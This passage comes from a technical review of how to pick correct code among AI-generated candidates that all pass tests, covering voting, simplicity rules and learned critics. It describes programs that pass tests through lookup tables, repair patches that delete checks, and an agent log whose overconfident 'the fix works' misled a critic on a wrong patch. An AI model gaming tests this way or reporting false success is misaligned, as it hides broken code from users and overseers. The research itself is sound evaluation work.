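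The third assumption is the weak point for tied pools, because it treats every failure of a wrong program as independent of the others. Suppose that a wrong program passes a correct test 80 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, if B and D are both wrong, the chance that D fails exactly the same three of the 23 tests as B is about one in 11,000. B and D were in fact certain to match, because they contain the same mistake, but the calculation counts the match as strong evidence that they are correct.

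### Where CodeT loses correct answers

When CodeT submits a wrong program, the cause may be its scoring rule, the generated tests or the lack of any correct candidate. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) measured each cause in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, a study of whether small models can match large ones by making more attempts. They drew up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model that also wrote the tests.

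The researchers call a program's pattern of passed and failed tests its signature. A rule using only test results can't distinguish two programs with the same signature, so the researchers calculated how well an ideal rule would do by always picking the best signature in the pool. The gap between CodeT and this ideal rule is the loss from poor scoring. The remaining gap, between the ideal rule and a perfect selector, is the loss from tests that don't separate correct programs from wrong ones.

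| Benchmark | CodeT correct | Lost to the scoring rule | Lost to uninformative tests | No correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

(Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calls to many different code libraries, CodeT scored 54.7 per cent. The best possible use of the same test results would have scored 61.7 per cent, so a better voting rule could gain at most seven points. Better tests could gain up to 18.6 points more.

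A larger model didn't write much better tests. When Galanti and colleagues kept the programs fixed and replaced the 7B model that wrote the tests with a 32B model, CodeT's accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. They conclude that the tests leave out the behaviour that would expose the wrong programs.

They also compared CodeT with choosing the program that passes the most generated tests. With 50 candidates on MBPP+, CodeT was ahead by 6.1 points for the 1.5B model, 3.4 for the 7B model and 0.8 for the 32B model, though the 0.8-point lead could be chance. On HumanEval+, there was no clear difference at any size. This is some evidence that agreement among programs helps most when the model is weak.

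These pools were not limited to programs that passed the public tests, so the figures overstate what a tie-breaker could gain. In a separate run on BigCodeBench with 50 candidates per task, the 7B model reached 56.2 per cent with CodeT, and 67.8 per cent with a method that chose the program to which the model assigned the highest probability among those that passed the visible tests. A perfect selector would have reached 76.9 per cent, so a better tie-breaker could have added at most 9.1 points.

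### Puzzles with many rules that fit

The same problem occurs outside ordinary programming in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new input. A system can attempt this by writing programs that turn each input into its output. The example pairs are then the visible tests, and the answer for the new grid is a hidden one. Several rules often fit all the pairs, so a program can reproduce every example and still get the new grid wrong.

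SOAR is a system that trains language models on their own attempts at these puzzles. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, describe how it chooses an answer. Each model produces up to 6,000 programs per puzzle, and the system runs them on the test grid and groups them by output. In the main text, a grid's score is the sum of its programs' accuracies on the training pairs. The appendix gives a different formula:

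$$\text{weight} = \text{count} + 1000 \times \text{training accuracy}$$

Both formulas favour programs that fit the examples. If every program in two groups fits all the examples, both formulas reduce to counting the programs in each group, so the larger group wins. The benchmark allows two guesses, so SOAR submits the two grids with the highest scores.

The best single model solved 45.5 per cent of the 400 test puzzles. Voting over the pooled programs of five models solved 52 per cent, and a perfect selector would have solved 57.25 per cent. The vote therefore found the right answer for 208 of the 229 puzzles where some program had produced it. This good result comes partly from favouring programs that fit the examples, so it doesn't show how much counting votes improves on choosing at random among programs that all fit.

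Voting did less well on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce up to 29 candidates per test grid, working from a text version of the puzzle, an image or code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judged the candidates. Each read the reasoning behind all of them and ranked the two answers it rated most likely to be right. The system gave two points for a first choice and one for a second, and submitted the two answers with the most points.

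The 120 public puzzles have 167 test grids, and at least one candidate was right for 144 of them. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120 grids. The judges solved 127, and the seven extra solutions each came from a minority of candidates. In one puzzle, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and a single candidate was right. The candidates agreed on the main rule and differed only over what happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities.

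The judges still missed 17 grids for which a correct candidate existed. In one, the training pairs show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judge dismissed the few that dealt with them as outliers. Reading the reasoning doesn't settle the question when the examples leave it open. (In one other case, a judge combined parts of several wrong candidates into a correct answer, which brought the total to 128.)

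Land tuned the judges on these same puzzles, so the gain on new ones may be smaller than seven. The candidates in each pool also weren't strictly tied, because a candidate that is only an answer grid can't be run on the training pairs.

Strong agreement was nevertheless a good sign. The system stopped early on 37 grids because the first eight candidates largely agreed, and it solved 36 of them, compared with 92 of the other 130. The one failure among the 37 involved a key that matched symbols to colours. Every candidate assumed that the key worked as it had in the examples, but it had to be read in reverse.

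### How often mistakes coincide

Engineers relied on mistakes being independent long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a safety-critical system follows the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, so the set resembled a pool of AI outputs that all pass the available tests.

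Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126.

Voting among these programs would still have helped, but their shared mistakes made it much less effective than it would have been with independent failures. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and that two or more of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. With independent failures, the second figure would have been about one.

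Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

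Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Programs can also go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer can, so these rates don't carry over directly to code. More worryingly, accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often than weak ones did, even when they had different developers and designs. If this also holds for code, then as models improve, voting could become less useful for catching their remaining errors.

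Models also share mistakes when they check work. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks, one of which was to review 357 short Python programs, 157 of them with a planted bug. When asked again, the same model made almost the same errors. The median correlation between repeated votes was 1.00, and a majority of three votes was hardly better than a single vote.

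Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. In a simplified model where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, Li and Hai show that even an infinitely large majority has an error rate of

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here p is the probability that one voter is right, which must be more than a half, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20 per cent towards about 14 per cent as voters are added. If the voters were independent, it would fall towards zero.

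A majority isn't always the best threshold either. If accepting a wrong program does more harm than rejecting a correct one, the system should require more approvals. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and used them to set thresholds for the other half. Thresholds that assumed independent errors cut the average loss on their scale from 60.25 with a simple majority to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations cut it further to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the harm done by each kind of error.

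### Does mixing model families help?

Using models from several developers looks like a natural way to make mistakes more independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is now the ordinary correlation between their errors, that rate is

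$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, so lowering the correlation reduces only the second term. Suppose both models accept 20 per cent of false claims. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. But if the more independent partner accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the rate is 9.5 per cent and most of the benefit is lost.

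The measured results were similar. Gorbett and colleagues used simple trained classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

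There is better evidence that variety helps to produce a correct candidate in the first place. Of the 130 ARC-AGI-2 grids on which Land's system ran all 29 attempts, six were solved only by image-based candidates, seven only by code-based ones and two only by text-based ones. For one puzzle, seven of the ten image-based candidates were right, compared with one of the eight text-based candidates and none of the 11 code-based ones, so the correct answer was in the pool but had only eight of the 29 votes. SOAR's pooled vote also beat its best single model, although the pool had five times as many programs as well as more variety.

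For voting, the choice of individual models seems to matter more than whether they come from different families. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent between pairs of models, but same-family and mixed pairs differed by less than one percentage point on average. Designers would do better to measure how often two models fail together on a labelled sample than to assume that different developers' models make different mistakes.

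## Is the simplest passing candidate the safest?

Voting goes wrong when many candidates share a mistake. A system can avoid this by judging each candidate on its own, and size is the easiest property to judge. The system submits the shortest or simplest candidate that passes all the tests. This takes almost no extra work, since it needs no new tests and no second model. The mathematical argument for this rule is sound, but the argument requires far more tests than most tasks have.

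### Why short programs seldom pass by luck

There are few short programs. If we write programs as strings of bits, with no program forming the beginning of another, at most 1,024 programs have ten bits or fewer, and at most about a million have 20 or fewer. A wrong program occasionally passes every test by luck. A small set of programs is unlikely to contain one that does, but a very large set almost certainly will.

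The *Occam bound* makes this precise. (Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations.) Suppose a program of L bits passes m tests, drawn independently from the inputs it will meet in use. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

$$\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give this form of the bound. The proof has three steps:

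1. A program with error rate ε passes m independent tests with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
2. Allow each program of L bits a probability of $\delta\,2^{-L}$ of passing by luck. In a code of this kind, the allowances for all programs add up to at most δ.
3. Set $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ equal to the allowance and solve for ε.

The bound covers all programs at once, so it still holds if a search tried thousands of programs on the tests and kept one that passed.

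The bound is useful only with many tests. A program of 50 characters, at eight bits each, has 400 bits. With δ = 0.05, the top of the fraction is about 280. Twenty tests therefore give a bound of about 14, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only above about 280 tests, and 10,000 tests bring it down to about 0.028. Program B in the median example has 55 characters and passed three tests, so the bound is useless for it too.

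If the model wrote its n candidates without seeing the tests, we can replace L ln 2 with ln n, which gives a much tighter bound. With 16 candidates and 20 random tests, the bound is about 0.29. But it is the same for all the candidates, whatever their length, so it gives no reason to choose the shortest.

The Occam bound is closely related to the *minimum description length* principle, which treats learning as compression. In its simplest form, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, one chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

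$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

Here L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(D | H) is the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. The sequence 0001 repeated 2,500 times compresses very well because a one-line loop can print it. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence.

A candidate that passes every test gives the right outputs for those tests, so L(D | H) is zero and the principle reduces to choosing the shortest program. A lookup table resembles the program for the coin tosses because it stores the expected outputs without using any pattern in them.

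### Assumptions that fail in practice

The bound assumes that the tests are random draws from real use. In the median example, every visible test has an odd-length list. B would pass 10,000 such tests, and the bound would correctly imply that B is reliable on odd-length lists, but it wouldn't cover even-length ones.

In such cases, a preference for short programs can favour the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes a model that learns to work through nested calculations. The result of an inner calculation stays visible in the text, and in the training examples it happens to equal the final answer. Copying that value is a shortcut like B. It can be a shorter rule than doing the calculation, and it fits all the training data, but it fails when the surrounding text changes.

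Length also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print the same data differ by at most a fixed constant. The constant hardly matters with a lot of data, but Grünwald warns that with a small sample, the choice may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Python's standard library includes a correct median function, so the line `from statistics import median` solves the task in 29 characters, about half the length of B. In a language without such a function, a correct program would probably be longer than B.

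Finally, the code that defines length must be fixed before anyone sees the tests. Otherwise, one could invent a language in which the lookup table C is a one-bit command. The same condition applies when length is defined as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the program, because the model may have seen the tests in training.

### Measures of simplicity

The most direct measure of simplicity is the number of characters or tokens (the words, numbers and symbols that make up the code). Counting characters penalises long names and comments, which don't affect what a program does. Syntax-tree size avoids this by counting grammatical constructions. In *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification*, Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021) measure a program's size by multiplying the number of grammar rules needed to build it by the number of bits needed to name one rule.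 In a grammar with four rules, x + 1 takes three rules of two bits each, so its size is six bits.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program's control flow, which equals the number of branch points plus one. Halstead effort is calculated from the operators and operands in the code. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses this second measure to choose among generated programs that model how players behave in a game, selecting the program with the lowest effort among those that score within 0.005 of the best. For a patch, the natural measure is the size of the change to the existing code.

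The four median candidates compare as follows, with spaces and line breaks included in the characters but not in the tokens.

| Measure | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (lookup table) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 131 | 55 | 92 | 83 |
| Tokens | 52 | 22 | 44 | 25 |
| Lines | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Independent paths | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct program is the most complex of the four by every measure. It needs a branch and a longer formula to handle even-length lists, and the visible tests don't require either. A missing corner case usually makes a program shorter, so preferring simpler programs will often favor this kind of mistake.

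Choosing the simplest candidate works better against lookup tables, but only if there are enough tests. In both characters and tokens, B and D are shorter than C, but C is also shorter than A. Each further test with a list of three one-digit numbers would add 14 characters or ten tokens to C and nothing to A. C would become longer than A at the fourth test in tokens and at the sixth in characters. For large programs, it takes many more tests before the lookup table is longer than the genuine program. The table in SpecBench's lookup-table compiler was less than half as long as the genuine compiler it replaced.

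Choosing the smallest expression for each part of a program can still make the whole program large. Ji and colleagues show this with Eusolver, a tool that builds programs from examples by combining small expressions with if-statements. When the right answer is x + 1, Eusolver may use a separate constant for each example, because a constant is smaller than x + 1. The resulting program is a lookup table that grows with the number of examples.

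### Choosing among programs that fit every example

In their theoretical analysis, Ji and colleagues define an Occam solver as one that, with high probability, returns a program not much larger than the target program, even as the number of examples grows. A solver that always returns the smallest program consistent with the examples qualifies, but one that picks a consistent program at random does not.

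This result doesn't apply to a pool of AI outputs that all pass the tests, because the random rule is equally likely to pick any consistent program in the language, however long or strange. A language model is already more likely to write programs that resemble human code, so picking at random from its candidates is a much stronger baseline.

Excel's FlashFill feature writes a small program that transforms text according to the user's examples, and many programs usually fit. In one case, a user wanted to put "Mr." before each name and gave the example "Roger" to "Mr. Roger". More than ten million programs fit this example, including some that copy the "r" in "Mr." from the end of "Roger" and would fail on "Simon".

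*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) compared two ways of choosing among programs that all pass the available tests. One was a hand-written rule that picked the smallest and simplest program. The other was a ranking learned from other tasks, using features such as the length of the copied text and whether the same separator appears on both sides of it.

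The simplicity rule needed an average of 4.17 examples per task, and the learned ranking needed 1.49. In one split with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking succeeded from a single example on 91 tasks, and the simplicity rule did so on none. For 72 tasks, the simplicity rule used all five available examples without finding the right program.

One of Singh and Gulwani's examples shows why program size is a poor guide. To extract "Cambridge" from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145", one program takes the third alphabetic word and another takes the text between the first two commas. Both work here, but for an address in Los Angeles the first returns only "Los". The second is better because commas are a likely boundary for a city name, which has little to do with the program's length. Singh and Gulwani's results show that simplicity was a weaker signal than the learned ranking, but not whether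 it was better than chance, because they did not include random choice in the comparison.

The best evidence for simplicity comes from genetic programming, which evolves programs by random change and selection. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (2017), Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues simplified evolved programs that passed every training case on 24 introductory programming problems. They removed random pieces from each program and kept a removal only if the results on the training cases stayed the same. They ran five versions of this procedure 100 times on each program.

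The share of programs that also passed the unseen tests rose from 65 per cent before simplification to 76 per cent afterwards. About a third of the programs that had failed these tests passed once simplified, while only about 1 per cent of those that had passed then failed.

Helmuth and colleagues compared each program with its own shortened version, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. However, they shortened programs instead of choosing among them, and evolved programs contain a lot of useless code left over from random changes. Most shrank to half their size or less. Code from a language model probably has less to remove, and some of what looks removable may be important. In the median example, the same procedure could delete program A's branch for even-length lists, since no visible test uses it, and A would then behave just like B.

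### Small patches and deleted functionality

The case for simplicity seems stronger in program repair, because most of a faulty program already works. Each additional change could break something the tests don't cover, and a small patch is easier for a developer to review. DirectFix, a repair tool from 2015, therefore looks for the simplest change that makes the tests pass. Ji and colleagues list program repair among the fields where choosing the simplest program has proved effective.

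The Occam bound also looks better for patches, because we only need to count the bits in the change. A ten-character patch has 80 bits, so the bound becomes informative at about 59 tests. But the existing tests don't count towards those 59 if developers already used them when writing the original program. For most of the bugs in the main GenProg benchmark, only one test exposed the fault.

The smallest change that passes is often a deletion. In 2015 Qi, Long and colleagues examined patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. *Automatic Patch Generation via Learning from Successful Human Patches* (Long, 2018) reports the results. The table counts the patches that gave correct outputs on every test in the suite. Patches in the last column were equivalent to deleting one line or block, or to inserting one statement that makes the program return or exit early.

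| Tool | Plausible patches | Equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 (95%) |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 (84%) |
| AE | 27 | 22 (81%) |

Suppose a check wrongly rejects a valid file, and one test exposes the error. Removing the check makes that test pass, and the other tests still pass unless one of them contains a file that the program should reject. Some patches that Qi and colleagues examined removed useful features or introduced security holes, including buffer overflows.

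To see how much deletion alone could achieve, the researchers built Kali, which can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early return. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the benchmark's 105 bugs and correct ones for three. AE had the same totals, and GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for two.

Kali's deletions are about as small as patches can be, but they were wrong for 24 of the 27 bugs. A tie-breaker that favours small patches should therefore treat deletions separately, for example by sending them to a person for review. Deletion is sometimes right, and the developers' own fix for one of the Python bugs removed 27 lines. Long suggests that patches like Kali's can still help developers find and understand a fault.

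### Code length and correctness

More recently, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs by 73 language models on LiveCodeBench, using standard tools that examine code without running it. Programs that passed the benchmark's tests were longer on average than those that failed, with somewhat more comments and blank lines. More accurate models also tended to write longer and more complex code. One likely reason is that some failed programs were incomplete and so looked simple.

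Huang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on only the correct programs. The differences between models remained, and correct solutions to hard problems were still much longer than correct solutions to easy ones. Correct solutions from Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, averaged 11 lines of code on easy problems and 41 on hard ones.

Qwen3's correct solutions averaged 5.2 style and quality warnings from the tools on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but the rate per 100 lines of code fell from 46 to 34. Choosing the program with the fewest warnings would therefore partly mean choosing the shortest one.

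The link between longer code and correctness may come mostly from differences between models. Huang and colleagues give separate figures for ten models, the most accurate from each developer. On medium problems, all ten models' correct programs were shorter on average than their programs overall. On hard problems, this was true of eight. So within one model's output, the failing programs were usually longer, the reverse of the overall pattern. This doesn't show that shorter programs are safer, because even within one difficulty level, the harder problems probably need more code and cause more failures. On HumanEval, where the researchers tested 29 of the models, the link between correctness and longer code was weaker.

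An earlier result suggests that shorter programs may be the better choice. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses generated programs to predict what people and software agents will do next. In two test environments, higher accuracy was associated with shorter programs, although the method did not reward brevity. However, the comparison is between averages for different numbers of generated programs, so generating more programs may have made the chosen ones both shorter and more accurate.

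None of these comparisons measures simplicity as a tie-breaker. Huang and colleagues compare passing code with failing code, while a tie-breaker has to choose among programs for the same task that have all passed. Searches found no study of simplicity as a way to choose among model-written programs that all pass. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 ways of choosing among 100 candidate reconstructions of a program's source code, but none was based on length.

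The experiment would be easy to run. LiveCodeBench's public archive has ten programs per problem from each model, of which Huang and colleagues used only the first. Researchers could keep the programs that pass the public examples, pick the shortest for each problem, and check whether it passes the hidden tests more often than one picked at random from the same set. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to expect the shortest passing program to be correct more often than a random one. Choosing the simplest program may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as maintainers' dislike of verbose patches.

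## Can a learned critic pick the correct candidate?

A *learned critic* is a model, trained or prompted, that reads the request and a candidate and judges whether the candidate is correct. Unlike a program's length, this judgment depends on what the user asked for. In the median example, a critic could read program B, notice that the request covers even-length lists but the code doesn't, and reject the program without running it.

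The two experiments that come closest to measuring what a critic adds after testing found gains of about three to six percentage points. Developers of coding agents often report gains of ten points or more, but most of their critics chose from all the candidates, including many that ordinary tests would have removed.

### Kinds of critic

| Kind | Trained on | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
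| Classifier | Past attempts, labelled by hidden tests | The request and the patch, often with the full work log | A probability that the patch is correct |
| Single-candidate judge | Usually only general training | The request and one candidate | Reasoning in words, then a score |
| Pairwise judge | Usually only general training | The request and two candidates | Reasoning in words, then the better candidate |
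| Rubric | Usually only general training | The request and the repository, then each patch | The share of checklist items the patch satisfies |
| Test predictor | Records of real test runs | The patch and the tests | A predicted test report and a verdict |

The work log is the record of an agent's stated reasoning, its commands and their output. A classifier is usually a language model that answers YES or NO, and its score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

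$$s=\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})}$$

This score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare. A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 produces many ties. Pairwise comparison avoids them but takes more calls, since comparing every pair among 26 candidates takes 325. (Some critics read the generating model's internal activity instead of its text, and a later section covers them.)

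### R2E-Gym: a critic that breaks test ties

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied selection by a classifier and by generated tests, first separately and then combined. The coding agent solved 34.4 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems with one attempt. A perfect selector choosing among 26 patches per problem would have solved 64.4 per cent.

A second agent explored each repository and wrote scripts of ten tests each. The system kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, then ranked them by how many of the generated tests they passed. Choosing from all 26 candidates this way solved 43.7 per cent of the tasks.

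The generated tests often left patches tied. For most problems, fewer than 20 per cent of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests passed before any fix, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed on the reference fix, mostly because of errors in the tests. For a few problems, up to 10 per cent of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

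The classifier, a 14-billion-parameter model, also chose from all 26 candidates and solved 42.8 per cent. When Jain and colleagues trained it on the final patch without the work log, it solved only 37.6 per cent. They conclude that the classifier relies heavily on the agent's stated reasoning. For one wrong patch to SymPy, the parts of the log that carried the most weight in its verdict included "Great! The fix works" and a claim to have handled edge cases.

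The classifier chose better with logs, which contain evidence such as the output of the agent's own tests, so the fall to 37.6 per cent doesn't show that logs are misleading overall. But an agent that overlooks an error will probably report success just as confidently as one that made no error, so its statements are least useful for detecting the hidden failures that matter in a tied pool.

The hybrid method adds the two scores together. If patch k passes $T_k$ generated tests and has a classifier score of $s_k$, its total is

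$$H_k=\begin{cases}T_k+s_k & \text{if } s_k \text{ is among the } n \text{ highest}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because $T_k$ is a whole number and $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1, the classifier's score can only reorder patches that pass the same number of tests. A patch with eight passes and a score of 0.3 beats one with seven passes and 0.95, but loses to one with eight passes and 0.6. The method also excludes every patch outside the classifier's top n.

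The hybrid solved 51.0 per cent, or 49.8 per cent without the top-n rule, when the classifier only broke ties. The most useful comparison for a tie-breaker is between that 49.8 per cent and the 43.7 per cent solved using the tests alone, a gain of about six points. Part of that gain could depend on how the tests-only method broke its own ties. The tied patches had equal scores on tests written by a model, but had not necessarily passed them all.

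Adding tests helped more than adding patches. With 16 patches, the hybrid solved 47.6 per cent. Five more patches raised this to 48.4 per cent, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3 per cent.

### SWE-RM: accuracy, calibration and choice

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a larger classifier that can read logs of up to 256,000 tokens. It chose from 32 candidates per problem on SWE-bench Verified, with no filtering by tests. This raised the share of problems solved by Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6 per cent with a single attempt to 62.0, and by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0 to 74.6.

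They compared it with two earlier classifiers, from the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE projects. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Coder-Flash.

| Classifier | AUC | Calibration error | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | – | 51.6% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rates. If patches with scores near 0.9 are correct only 60 per cent of the time, the classifier is badly calibrated.

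SWE-Gym's classifier had almost the same AUC as SWE-RM, but using it to choose patches worked no better than making a single attempt. One likely reason is that the AUC pools patches from all 500 problems. A classifier can get a good AUC by recognising which problems are easy, but this doesn't help it choose between two patches for the same problem. Better calibration doesn't necessarily help either, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same patch on top. Calibration matters more when a system has to decide whether to submit anything. A critic meant for tie-breaking should therefore be tested on choosing between candidates for the same task.

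Some of SWE-RM's lead probably comes from reading longer logs. Most earlier critics were limited to 32,000 tokens. With that limit, Shum and colleagues could score only 12.5 per cent of the logs, and their classifier solved 67.4 per cent of problems with Qwen3-Coder-Max. With the full 256,000 tokens, it could score every log and solved 74.4 per cent.

### Checklists built from the repository

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for each problem, typically with about 20 items. The items cover where the changes should be, what the issue requires, how the code should behave when it runs, and whether the patch weakens tests or makes unrelated changes. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks every item as met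 or not, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. Neither model sees the work log, and nobody runs the patch.

They tested this on SWE-bench Verified with two models, each writing 16 patches per problem. Every method chose from all 16.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
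| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 judging each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The direct judge was given only the issue and the patch, so it was a fairly weak baseline. Access to the repository explains part of the checklist's lead. When Claude wrote the checklist from the issue alone, the score fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. Which model wrote the checklist mattered more. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own patches, the score was only about 45 per cent, lower than with GPT-5's direct judgement. The method works best when a strong model checks a weaker one, so a system that already uses the strongest model for its patches may gain less.

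The checklists also caught errors that the hidden tests missed. In one problem, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a user saved a figure containing a small inset chart. A patch by Qwen3-32B avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed the hidden tests. But the layout code then ignored the inset, so the saved figure was wrong. The checklist required the fix to preserve the inset's position and size, so the patch got a low score.

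GPT-5 reviewed such disagreements for a sample of 100 problems, using the reference fixes and hidden tests. When a patch passed the hidden tests but had a low checklist score, GPT-5 rated 54 per cent of the failed checklist items as useful, often because they pointed to a missed cause or edge case. Most of the other items were faulty, for example because they required one particular implementation. These ratings come from another model and may be wrong, but they suggest that a low score is a reason to examine a patch more closely but not enough to reject it.

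### Predicting test results

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the result of running the tests. The model writes out its reasoning and a test report, then gives a verdict of 0 or 1. The system runs the model three times on each candidate and submits the candidate with the highest average verdict. With eight candidates per problem and no prior filtering, this raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0 to 68.2 per cent. The classifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4 per cent on the same candidates, and one from the OpenHands project reached 59.6.

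However, the predictor's input includes the reference fix and the hidden tests. A system working on an open issue has neither, and if it had the tests it could run them. The 68.2 per cent therefore shows how well a model can imitate a test run when given the answer, and doesn't estimate how well a critic would do in practice. Even with this help, only about 75 per cent of the predictor's verdicts were right.

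The comparison with the older critics is also uneven because those critics read the work logs. In this experiment, a second model had simulated the program output in the logs, so some of the evidence the critics relied on may have been false.

### Choosing among patches that survive testing

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses tests to narrow the candidates, then has a model choose among those left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten patches for each issue, each with its own test script. The system runs every script on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most, preferring shorter ones if there is a tie. The model then compares the three and can write a new test to tell them apart. After seeing how each patch does, it either chooses one or writes another test.

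| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% |
| Most generated tests passed, ties broken at random | 53.0% |
| Model chooses from all ten | 52.0% |
| Model chooses from the top three | 55.6% |
| Model chooses from the top three and can write new tests | 57.4% |
| Perfect selector | 69.8% |

The model did slightly worse than the tests when it chose from all ten patches, but 2.6 points better than the tests alone when it chose from the three that scored highest on them. Writing new tests added another 1.8 points. The top three were not always tied, so the model could pick a patch with a lower test score, and the cut to three could remove a correct patch that had tied with the others. The study therefore doesn't isolate tie-breaking either, but it is one of the few that compare a model's choice with random choice among the patches that did best on the tests.

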